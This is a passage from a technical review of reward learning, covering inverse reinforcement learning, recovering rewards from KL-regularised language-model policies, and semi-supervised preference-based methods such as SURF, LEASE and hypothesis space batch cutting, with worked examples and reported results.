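A reward $r$ with a gap of zero is in the feasible set, and a larger gap means lower compatibility. The compatible set contains the rewards whose gap is at most some threshold $\Delta$.

In their example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup. She likes the muffin slightly more than the cake and hates the soup, but we only ever see her eat the muffin.

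| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly above muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup far above both | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly above muffin, cake far below | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all of the last three rewards, although a cook who relied on "cake slightly above muffin" would hardly ever disappoint her. The gap separates that reward from "soup far above both", but not from the reward in the last row, because watching her eat muffins does not show how she would choose between cake and soup. Lazzati and colleagues say that no refinement of the measure can identify the true reward without further information, such as preferences. Here a single label, such as her saying that she prefers cake to soup, would remove the last row from the remaining set.

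The graded measure also needs much less data. Suppose there are a million equally likely prompts, each with a polite and a rude answer, and a reward that gives every polite answer the same score $\theta$, between −1 and 1, and every rude answer zero. If the observed model is polite on every prompt, the feasible set contains every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. If it is rude on one prompt, only $\theta = 0$ is left, because a positive $\theta$ would make the rude answer a mistake and a negative $\theta$ would make the polite ones mistakes. So we would have to check every prompt to learn the feasible set. The example adapts a proof in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) that learning the set can take at least as many queries to the expert as there are situations the expert might face. The gap avoids this problem because a single rude answer barely changes it. For $\theta = 1$,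 the gap rises only from zero to one millionth.

### Estimating the gap

No algorithm can list infinitely many rewards, so Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one candidate at a time and decides whether its gap is below the threshold. It has four steps:

1. Explore the environment without any particular reward in mind, and record where each action leads.
2. Use these records to estimate $J^*(r)$, the best return achievable under the candidate reward.
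3. Estimate the expert's return by adding up the candidate reward over each of its recorded runs and averaging the totals.
4. Subtract the expert's return from the best return and compare the difference with the threshold.

This requires no labels, and the same records can be used for every candidate reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated gaps of all the candidates are within $\epsilon$ of the true ones. In that case, the algorithm can misclassify only rewards whose true gap is within $\epsilon$ of the threshold.

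For rewards between 0 and 1, runs of $H$ steps and a finite list of $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidates, the third step needs about

$$\frac{2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}$$

runs of the expert. With single-step runs, a million candidates, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this is about 3,640, the same as Balcan and Blum's number of unlabelled pairs for an imperfectly compatible target.

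Exploration can require far more data. Lazzati and colleagues give bounds for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these are

$$\frac{H^3 d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta \ \text{ expert runs} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H^5 d}{\epsilon^2}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\ \text{ exploratory runs.}$$

Neither bound includes the number of possible situations, so the method can in principle handle very large environments. The second bound grows quickly with task length, however, and doubling $H$ multiplies it by 32. For small environments without this linear structure, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can explore much more efficiently than theirs in the worst case. Their 2024 paper contains no experiments.

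Without exploration, even unlimited recordings may not determine the gap. In a counterexample from Lazzati and colleagues, every recorded run begins with the same action. The expert's gap is 1 if the untried action leads to a rewarding state, and 0 otherwise. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest gaps that fit the recordings.

When a language model answers a single prompt, its response is the whole outcome, so it has no unknown environment to explore. The difficulty is finding the highest score that any text could get under a candidate reward function. The best of a hundred sampled responses underestimates this maximum, which makes the candidate look more compatible with the model's outputs than it is. A harder search may find nonsense that a learned reward model overrates, and the gap between the highest score found and the score of the model's actual response would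 then mostly reflect the reward model's errors on strange texts.

### Learning from several imperfect policies

Few producers of outputs are optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that we observe several policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, each with a known limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far it falls short under the true reward. Their joint feasible set contains the rewards that respect every limit:

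$$\{\, r : J^*(r) - J^{\pi_k}(r) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k \,\}.$$

To fix the scale, they require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all combinations of state and action.

Observing another policy can never enlarge this set. The set is certain to shrink if the new policy's limit is low enough relative to the share of its time it spends on combinations of state and action that the earlier policies didn't cover. For example, if the earlier policies covered 100 combinations and the new one spends 20% of its time on others, its limit has to be below $0.2/100 = 0.002$ to guarantee that the set shrinks.

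Kim and colleagues also bound how bad the truly best policy can look under any reward left in the set. The bound is small if some mixture of the observed policies behaves almost like the best policy. It can also be small when every observed policy is poor, as long as each badly wrong reward makes at least one of them look worse than that policy's limit allows.

To test this, they simulated a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each observed policy used one portal correctly and otherwise took the best route that ignored portals. With one policy in the data, the best policy under the learned reward fell short of the optimum by 0.389. With all twenty, the shortfall was 0.043. They compared these results with maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a single reward to the pooled behaviour under the exponential assumption that Finn and colleagues used. Its shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because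 it assigns high reward to whatever the policies do often, including their shared mistakes.

They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools. The training data came from five simulated sources, each of which called only one of the tools correctly. With all five sources, the learned scores ranked the correct sequence above a near miss 75% of the time, up from 64% with one source. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant score would achieve. The result supports the theory, but one near miss in four still scored above the correct sequence, and the sources' skills divided the task unusually neatly.

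The limits $\epsilon_k$ are a strong assumption, because setting them requires knowing how far each source falls short under a reward not yet identified. If a limit is too tight, it excludes the intended reward, so when the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting loose and tightening gradually. Even correct limits leave the constant reward in the set, since every policy is optimal for it. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward that best separates the observed policies from a baseline known to be worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning.

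### Reading a reward from a model's probabilities

The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the same language model before this stage of training, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

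and the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we take logarithms and subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y') = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_r(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right].$$

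*Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov and colleagues, uses this relationship during training, and the same formula can recover a reward from a policy after training.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and the trained model gives A 80% of the time. The reward difference is

$$\beta\left[\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right] = \beta\ln 4 \approx 1.39\beta.$$

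Inferring which answer the reward favours also requires knowing how often the reference model gave each one. If the reference model had already given A 90% of the time, the difference in reward between A and B would be $\beta\ln(4/9)$, or about $-0.81\beta$, so the reward would favour B even though the trained model still answers A 80% of the time.

A KL-regularised policy is much more informative than the muffin example, because a policy that always takes its best option reveals only which option that is. The KL-regularised policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model could write, and those probabilities determine the reward difference between any two of those responses. Only the shift $f(x)$, which adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt, remains undetermined.

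Lazzati and colleagues' gap also carries over to this kind of training, a case that they do not work out themselves. If we measure the shortfall in the penalised objective, it equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where $\pi$ is the observed policy and $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the candidate reward. For the model that moved from 50% to 80%:

| Candidate reward difference, A minus B | Best policy's share of A | Gap |
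|---|---|---|
| $1.39\beta$ | 80% | 0 |
| $2.20\beta$ | 90% | $0.04\beta$ |
| 0 | 50% | $0.19\beta$ |
| $-1.39\beta$ | 20% | $0.83\beta$ |

A reward of zero no longer fits perfectly, because a model trained on it would have stayed at 50%.

To apply the formula, we need the probabilities from both models. For short answers, we can estimate them by sampling. If 80 of 100 samples are A, the 95% interval for the reward difference runs from about $0.9\beta$ to $1.9\beta$. Long responses almost never repeat, so for those we need access to the probabilities the models compute.

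We also need $\beta$ to work out the size of the difference. If $\beta$ is 1, the difference of $1.39\beta$ is 1.39, and labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model would prefer A 80% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the difference is only 0.14, and they would prefer A 53% of the time. A model can therefore favour one output much more strongly than the people whose judgements trained it.

### Whose reward the outputs reveal

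The formula recovers the reward that shaped the model. This is the labellers' reward only if the earlier training captured what they wanted.

Suppose that A is a long answer and B a short one, and the labellers' intended reward puts B ahead by 0.6. The reward model used in training has a bias towards length that adds 2 points to A, so it puts A ahead by 1.4. With $\beta=1$ and an even reference, the trained model gives A about 80% of the time. The formula correctly recovers the 1.4 difference used in training, although the labellers prefer B. More outputs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the length bias.

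This also makes it risky to use a model's outputs to check a new reward model. If the new reward model shares the old one's bias towards length, it will look highly compatible with the outputs because of that bias. Outputs from a model without reward training avoid this problem, but they reflect the choices of the people who wrote its training text, who were not maximising any known reward.

### What stays ambiguous when the training process is known

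Skalse and colleagues' work on partial identifiability shows that some rewards can remain indistinguishable even when we know exactly how a reward turned into behaviour. For example, suppose an agent can run a search tool that finds the right document half the time. A reward of 1 for the right document and 0 for the wrong one has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for either. An agent that maximises average reward will behave identically under both, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which reward it is maximising.

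One reply is that this ambiguity does no harm, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour are interchangeable. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview by a contributor to that paper, cautions against judging rewards by their numerical distance. Two reward functions can be far apart numerically and rank all policies the same way, or be nearly identical and rank them in opposite orders. On this view, the size of the remaining set matters less than whether the rewards in it lead to different behaviour.

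The reply holds as long as the environment stays the same. If a better search tool always finds the right document, using it is worth 1 under the first reward but still 0.5 under the second. An agent with an alternative worth 0.7 should then use the tool under the first reward but not under the second. The old behaviour could not have shown which reward was correct, but a label comparing a right document with a wrong one could have.

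### When the link between reward and behaviour is unknown

The developers of a language model know its training objective, reference model and $\beta$. Nobody has a comparable account of how people's wants lead to their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents this link as a *planner*, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. From behaviour, we learn only that $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward satisfies this equation for some planner, such as one that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

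It seems natural to choose the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For the person who always eats the muffin, these include:

- She wants nothing and eats muffins regardless.
- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and she always succeeds.
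- She wants to avoid whatever she in fact does, and she always picks the option she wants least.

Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Each of these three pairs takes only a few more instructions to write down than the behaviour, so each is close to the simplest possible. The result assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short.

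The same reasoning applies to any sensible explanation. If we reverse the reward and make the planner seek low reward instead of high, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few instructions. Preferring simpler programs therefore barely helps us tell what a person wants from the opposite. Watching the person in more environments may not help either, because both explanations can make the same predictions everywhere.

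Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that cultures differ in what they judge irrational, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to derive goals from behaviour.

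This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The reasonable explanation may well be complex, but so is human behaviour. The shortest program that generates the behaviour might do so using the person's actual goals and biases. The argument could also prove too much. We could "explain" every event in the universe with a law that lists the events, yet simplicity still seems useful in physics.

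Even if this reply is right, the reversed reward remains a problem. Suppose the reasonable pair is the simplest and its reversal is five bits longer. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so the odds in favour of the reasonable pair would be 32 to 1. More outputs would not improve those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

In practice, a few labels can rule out a reversed reward on the modest assumption that people choose what they want more often than what they do not want. The Bradley–Terry model includes this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of solution. They call such assumptions normative, meaning that no amount of observation could establish them, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Kim and colleagues' limits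 on suboptimality are another such assumption.

### When the assumed link is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour will be somewhat inaccurate. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* therefore treats sensitivity to such errors as the decisive question for IRL. IRL can learn from far more data than methods that need labels, but if small errors in the assumption cause large errors in the inferred reward, researchers should probably give up on IRL.

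With language models, a likely error is to assume that training reached the optimum. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward exceeds B's by 1. A model trained to the optimum would give B only about once in 22,000 answers. If training stops when the model gives A 80% of the time, the formula returns a difference of 0.14 instead of 1. If the model has reached 99% on another prompt with the same true difference, the formula returns 0.46. Both estimates rank the answers correctly, but they are too small and can't be compared with each other.

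Generalisation between prompts can even give the inferred reward the wrong sign. Suppose the training reward favours long answers to most questions but short answers to a few rare ones. Training may lengthen the model's answers to all questions, because most of the questions it trains on reward length. The formula would then return a reward for length on the rare questions, where the training reward penalised it.

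## Experiments in simulated control, where the true reward is known

Simulated control tasks come with a reward function, which researchers hide from the learner. They write a program, called a scripted teacher, that answers preference queries by adding up the hidden reward over each of two short clips of behaviour and choosing the clip with the higher total. After training, they can compare the learned reward with the hidden one and use the hidden reward to measure the agent's performance. With language models, researchers can't look up the reward that labellers intend, so an inferred reward with the wrong sign may go unnoticed.

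A scripted teacher doesn't make mistakes through fatigue or carelessness, so results obtained with it may not carry over to people. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, cite an earlier finding that PEBBLE performs 20% worse when 10% of the labels are wrong. PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, is the baseline in much of this work. Its agent first explores to gather varied experience, then learns from preference labels and rescores all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

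Results from control tasks may not carry over to text either. A simulated robot's position changes little from one time step to the next, and some of the methods below rely on this. Removing a few time steps from a clip of a walking robot rarely changes how good the walk looks, but removing the word "not" from an answer can reverse its meaning.

### Confident pseudo-labels and cropped clips

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added two techniques from image classification to PEBBLE. Their procedure has four steps:

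1. Take a pair of unlabelled clips from the agent's stored experience and let the reward model predict which one the teacher would prefer.
2. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, 0.99 on most tasks and 0.999 on three, adopt the prediction as a pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the pair.
3. Crop both 60-step clips to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, but let them start at different points. Keep the pseudo-label. Crop the teacher's labelled pairs in the same way.
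4. Train the reward model on both kinds of pair, with four unlabelled pairs drawn for each labelled one.

Pseudo-labelling and cropping each rely on a compatibility assumption. Pseudo-labelling favours reward functions that separate the unlabelled clips by wide gaps, which is the confidence criterion from the theory of compatible sets. For cropping, the assumption is that the intended reward is smooth in time, so a slightly shifted or shortened clip keeps its place in the ranking.

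A confidence criterion needs a fixed reward scale. The reward model in SURF limits the reward for each step to between −1 and 1, but this limit is loose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 99% confidence requires a total lead of 4.6 points. Over 50 steps, that is an average of 0.09 points per step, far below the maximum possible lead of 2 per step. The model can therefore still become much more confident by scaling up its scores.

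Pseudo-labels also carry little new information by themselves. During training, each pair pushes on the gap between its two scores with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability of the labelled answer. That strength is 0.01 for a pseudo-labelled pair at 99%, compared with 0.5 for a labelled pair on which the model is undecided. Cropping the clips can make the pseudo-label more useful. If the model is 99% sure about the full clips but only 70% sure about the cropped ones, the strength rises to 0.30.

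Park and colleagues tested SURF on six robotic manipulation tasks and three locomotion tasks, with between 100 and 10,000 labels per task and five runs of each experiment. For comparison, they trained an agent on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm PEBBLE also uses. With equal numbers of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on every task, and it matched the agent trained on the true reward on four of the manipulation tasks. On a window-opening task, SURF did so with 400 labels, while PEBBLE's developers had reported needing 2,500.

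On a walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labelling and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and the combination did best. The same was true of the window task and a hammering task. The advantage over PEBBLE was greatest with only 50 or 100 labels. Lowering the threshold to 0.95, a typical value in image classification, hurt performance. Drawing seven unlabelled pairs for each labelled one also hurt performance, but only slightly. Park and colleagues suspect that the larger share of unlabelled data led to overfitting. They could see these effects because they knew the true reward. Someone with only a few human labels would have much less evidence for choosing a threshold.

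SURF's single confidence threshold now looks dated. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns individual users' preferences, calibrates the reward model's scores for each user on that user's labelled pairs before assigning pseudo-labels. After each round it replaces all the pseudo-labels and restarts the reward model from random weights, which should make it harder for early mistakes to reinforce themselves.

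### Counting the actions between two states

A pseudo-label records which clip the reward model scores higher, but not by how much. In *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023) object that this discards information, and they add two terms to the training loss that act directly on the reward model.

The triplet loss compares the rewards along an unlabelled trajectory with those along two labelled ones, one that the teacher preferred and one that the teacher rejected. It pushes the unlabelled rewards closer to those of the preferred trajectory than to those of the rejected one, by at least a set margin. The loss is justified by assuming that the teacher would prefer any trajectory that nobody has asked about, which is a crude version of the idea that outputs come from an optimiser. This assumption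 may be roughly right late in training, when the agent is competent, but early on most unlabelled trajectories show the agent failing.

The other term concerns action distance, the expected number of actions that the current policy takes to get from one state to another. Verma and colleagues estimate it by counting the steps between two states from a recent trajectory. The reward model's second-to-last layer turns each state into a list of numbers, and the loss pushes the squared distance between the two lists towards the step count.

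The compatibility assumption here is that a good reward function uses features that reflect how many actions separate two states. This encourages similar rewards for states that are close in time, though the final layer can still give them different ones. The assumption suits a robot that is learning to walk better than one carrying a glass, since one careless action can separate a full glass from a broken one. The distance between two states' features is also the same in both directions, but breaking a glass takes far fewer actions than repairing it.

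Verma and colleagues tested the two losses on a four-legged walking task, using 1,000 scripted labels, and on a task in which an arm sweeps an object into a hole, using 10,000. On the walking task, PEBBLE earned a return of about 400, while the two losses combined earned about 980, matching the agent trained on the true reward. On the sweeping task, the combination succeeded almost every time. Each loss alone also did better than PEBBLE, but not as well as the combination.

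They report that SURF succeeded only about 75% of the time on the sweeping task, but they took that number from the published results instead of running SURF themselves. They also read those results as showing no gain over PEBBLE on the walking task, while Park and colleagues claim significant gains on locomotion. The experiment covers only two tasks and has no direct comparison, so it is weak evidence that the new losses are better than pseudo-labels.

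A related approach learns features from the environment's dynamics without assuming anything about which trajectories people prefer. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a network on every recorded transition to learn features of a state and action that predict the features of the next state. A linear layer on top of these features then learns the preferences. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) extends the method with two different prediction objectives. The approach assumes only that features useful for predicting what happens next are also useful for judging it, which is a weaker assumption than a match between distances and step counts.

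### Filtering generated pairs

In some applications, such as controlling a robotic exoskeleton, letting an untrained agent gather its own experience is dangerous. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore works offline, from a fixed set of recordings. It trains a model of the environment on the recordings and three reward models on 100 preference labels. The agent then acts inside the learned environment, producing new pairs of clips, which the reward models pseudo-label. This cycle repeats while the agent trains.

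LEASE keeps a pair only if its three reward models are confident about it and agree with one another. Their average confidence must be above 0.85 for locomotion or 0.95 for manipulation, and the standard deviation of their predicted probabilities must be below 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the algorithm that trains the agent. Like SURF, the method assumes that the intended reward leaves wide gaps between clips. It also assumes that reward models trained on the same labels are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. This second assumption fails if the labels favour a wrong answer, because all three models then learn it.

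Liu and colleagues bound the harm from wrong pseudo-labels. If at most a share $\eta$ of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the loss on any pair is at most $\Omega$, then

$$\big|\,\text{loss with pseudo-labels} - \text{loss with true labels}\,\big| \le \eta\,\Omega.$$

This term, $\eta\Omega$, reappears in their bound on the reward model's expected loss. Generating more pairs shrinks another term in the bound but does not reduce $\eta\Omega$.

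The bound can be too loose to be reassuring. In the manipulation experiments, filtered pseudo-labels were right 87.4% of the time, so $\eta$ is about 0.13. If the reward model's confidence never exceeds 99%, $\Omega$ is 4.6 and the bound is about 0.58. For comparison, a reward function that gives every clip the same score has a loss of 0.69. Stricter confidence filtering can also increase the loss from each remaining mistake. When a pseudo-label is wrong, the loss on the true label is 1.9 at 85% confidence and 3.0 at 95%.

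The filter improved accuracy by only two points, from 85.4% with no filter to 87.4% with both tests. Its effect on the agent's performance was sometimes larger. On a running task, with one of the two training algorithms, the agent scored 59.1 with the 100 labels alone, 54.5 with unfiltered pseudo-labels added and 60.2 with filtered ones added.

The main experiments covered twelve datasets, with three runs on each. Scores range from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The results for 2,000 labels come from an earlier paper. CQL and IQL are standard algorithms for learning a policy from recordings.

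| Algorithm and tasks | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, locomotion | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| IQL, locomotion | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| CQL, manipulation | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| IQL, manipulation | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

With CQL on locomotion, LEASE recovered nearly all of the gain that the missing 1,900 labels would have brought. But about two thirds of the recovered gain came from a single dataset, on which the score had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. With IQL, LEASE recovered only about a tenth of the gain from the missing labels. The largest shortfalls were on recordings that included expert behaviour. Liu and colleagues explain that these recordings cover too narrow a range of situations, and that the generated pairs are limited in the same way.

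People supplied the preference labels for the locomotion tasks, while the simulator's true reward still measured the agent's performance. The locomotion results therefore include some of the noise in human judgement that a scripted teacher's labels lack. But the benchmark's tasks may be too easy to show how many labels a method saves. When Liu and colleagues cut the number of labels from 100 to 20, LEASE's average fell only from 64.4 to 63.6 on locomotion and from 71.3 to 68.6 on manipulation. They say the benchmark's rewards are simple enough to learn from very few preferences.

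### Lower bounds instead of best guesses

SURF and LEASE assign a definite preference to each unlabelled pair they use. If that preference is wrong and makes a bad action look good, the agent will learn to take that action. A cautious alternative is to assume the worst about unlabelled experience. Work on this approach uses numerical rewards as labels instead of preferences, but the problem is the same, since most of the recorded experience has no label.

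The simplest version, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), gives every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, often zero. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found this surprisingly effective in several domains. The agent still uses the unlabelled steps to learn where its actions lead, but the reward on those steps gives it no reason to imitate them.

The drawback is a persistent bias. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the average error equals the unlabelled share of the data multiplied by the average size of the reward on the unlabelled steps. If nine steps in ten have no label and their rewards average 1, the error is 0.9, and collecting ten times as much of both kinds of data does not change it. Reweighting the data can reduce this bias. The paper also includes a warning against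 simply predicting the missing rewards. In its tests, which used labelled steps from an expert and unlabelled steps from a random policy, even a well-tuned predictor generally did poorly, probably because the two kinds of data were so different.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, replace each missing reward with a lower bound that tightens as labels accumulate. The procedure is as follows:

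1. Fit a flexible model, such as a random forest, to the labelled rewards.
2. On the labelled data, fit a simple linear model to the errors of the forest.
3. On the unlabelled data, fit a linear model with the same features to the forest's predictions.
4. Add the two linear models to get an estimate $\hat R(s,a)$ of the reward for action $a$ in state $s$.
5. Subtract a multiple of the estimate's uncertainty.

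With $g$ for the features of $(s,a)$, $n_L$ and $n_U$ for the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps, and $\hat\Sigma_L$ and $\hat\Sigma_U$ for the estimated variability of the two linear fits, the lower bound is

$$\hat R(s,a) - z\,\sqrt{\frac{g^\top\hat\Sigma_L\, g}{n_L} + \frac{g^\top\hat\Sigma_U\, g}{n_U}}.$$

The multiplier $z$ sets how often the true reward may fall below the bound.

To see why the unlabelled data help, suppose we want only the average reward, the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and we have 100 labels. With the labels alone, the standard error is 0.1, so with $z = 1.96$ the lower bound lies 0.20 below the estimate. If the forest explains three quarters of the variance, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. With enough unlabelled steps to estimate the forest's average prediction almost exactly, the standard error falls to about 0.05, and the lower bound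 lies 0.10 below the estimate.

This is consistent with the result that unlabelled inputs leave the likelihood unchanged. The linear model only approximates the reward, and the best approximation depends on how often each situation occurs, which the unlabelled data show. If the linear model were exactly right, the forest could not make the bound tighter.

The method requires the labelled data to include everything the best policy would do, and the labelled and unlabelled data together to include everything any policy would do. It makes no assumption about wide gaps or clusters. Pseudo-labelling without a lower bound requires the labelled data alone to cover every policy, because the agent could pursue any behaviour whose reward is overestimated.

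The reward error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_L}$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of unlabelled steps. Under UDS, the error cannot fall below roughly the difference between the average reward and the lowest reward.

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods in a synthetic environment, on three MuJoCo locomotion tasks and on a simulation of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. In the synthetic environment, the lower-bound method and PDS (from the 2023 paper on data sharing) did best. UDS got worse as the amount of unlabelled data grew. On the locomotion tasks, the lower-bound method earned the highest reward in most cases, though that comparison did not include PDS.

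In the medical simulation, an implanted device chooses between two strengths of stimulation. It records brain signals every second, but the reward, which is based on how slowly the patient moves, arrives only every two minutes. This gave 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations. The table shows average cumulative rewards over 200 repetitions, where values closer to zero are better.

| Treatment of the unlabelled observations | Cumulative reward |
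|---|---|
| UDS: fill in the lowest reward | −1,205 |
| Ignore them | −1,198 |
| Ignore them, and use a cautious reward estimate | −1,179 |
| Pseudo-labelling: fill in the predicted reward | −1,166 |
| PDS: cautious about both the reward and long-term value | −1,142 |
| Zhu and colleagues: fill in the lower bound | −1,124 |

Giving unlabelled data the lowest reward worked worse than discarding it. The simulation may have favoured the new method, because Zhu and colleagues generated the "true" rewards with a random forest fitted to one patient's data, and their method also uses a random forest. The experiments show an advantage over basic pseudo-labelling, but they did not include SURF or LEASE, which learn from preferences and filter their pseudo-labels.

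### Choosing which pairs to label

Xie and colleagues use unlabelled outputs to choose questions for the labeller. They call their method hypothesis space batch cutting, where the hypothesis space is the consistent set. Each round has three steps:

1. Find 16 neural-network reward functions in the consistent set by starting the search from different points.
2. Plan new behaviour with the average of the 16 rewards, cut it into clips and compare the rewards' rankings of pairs of clips. Send a pair to the labeller only if the rewards disagree enough, and continue until ten pairs have labels.
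3. Remove the reward functions that contradict the answers.

If $n_+$ of the $M$ sampled rewards prefer one clip and $n_-$ prefer the other, the disagreement score is

$$\frac{4\,n_+ n_-}{M^2}.$$

The disagreement score is 0 when all the rewards agree and 1 when they split evenly. Xie and colleagues require a score above 0.75. With 16 rewards, a 12 to 4 split scores exactly 0.75 and fails, while an 11 to 5 split scores 0.86 and passes.

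As in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the unlabelled outputs only determine which questions are asked, and the labels narrow the set of reward functions. SURF instead trains on unlabelled pairs for which its reward model already makes confident predictions. Batch cutting skips those pairs, because an answer that every candidate predicts rules none of them out. However, the 16 samples may not represent the whole consistent set. If they all share a bias towards fast movement, for example, they may agree on the pairs that would expose it, and batch cutting would then not request labels for those pairs.

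Xie and colleagues prove that, if all the labels are correct, the number of labels needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, compared with $1/\epsilon$ in Balcan and Blum's bounds. Reducing the error from 10% to 0.1% would take about three times as many labels instead of a hundred times as many. Their bound also depends on the VC dimension of the reward model and on how quickly disagreement shrinks as the consistent set shrinks, and both terms could be large for a neural network.

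One wrong label is enough to remove the intended reward permanently. To prevent this, the method can tolerate a set number of contradictions per batch. With an allowance of 20%, a reward function stays if it agrees with at least eight of the ten labels in a batch. The guarantee holds only if no batch contains more errors than the allowance. If a labeller has an independent 20% chance of getting each label wrong, about a third of batches will contain more than two errors. The chance that ten batches all stay within the allowance is 2%.

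In the experiments, a scripted teacher answered the questions, and Xie and colleagues flipped some labels at random in each batch. They set the allowance equal to the true share of flipped labels, which a real user would not know. The baseline was PEBBLE's method of learning rewards. The table shows average true rewards over five runs:

| Task | Planning with the true reward | Baseline, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Baseline, 30% errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
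|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Two-legged walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

With correct labels, the two methods performed similarly on the first two tasks. Batch cutting did clearly better when there were many errors, because it tolerates contradictions rather than because it uses unlabelled clips. On the walking task with 20% errors, performance dropped sharply when Xie and colleagues set the allowance to zero, while an allowance of 30% did little harm. A separate test on the same task, with correct labels, isolated the effect of the unlabelled clips. The agent learned faster when the labeller saw only disputed pairs than when the method accepted pairs with little disagreement.

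## Experiments on language models with a small set of preference labels

The true reward is unknown in experiments on language models, so researchers test a reward model on preference labels that were not used to train it. A common test is RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

If accuracy on such a test rises after training on unlabelled outputs, the outputs may have ruled out wrong reward functions, or they may have given the network better features for computing scores. Better calibration could also explain the rise, because a model whose confidence matches how often it is right will choose more reliable pseudo-labels. To tell these explanations apart, we need a comparison with a model trained on the same labels alone, and ideally a control that uses the outputs without assuming anything about the reward. Studies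 also differ in what they count as "few labels", from 25 comparisons per person to a million in total.

### Training on the outputs first

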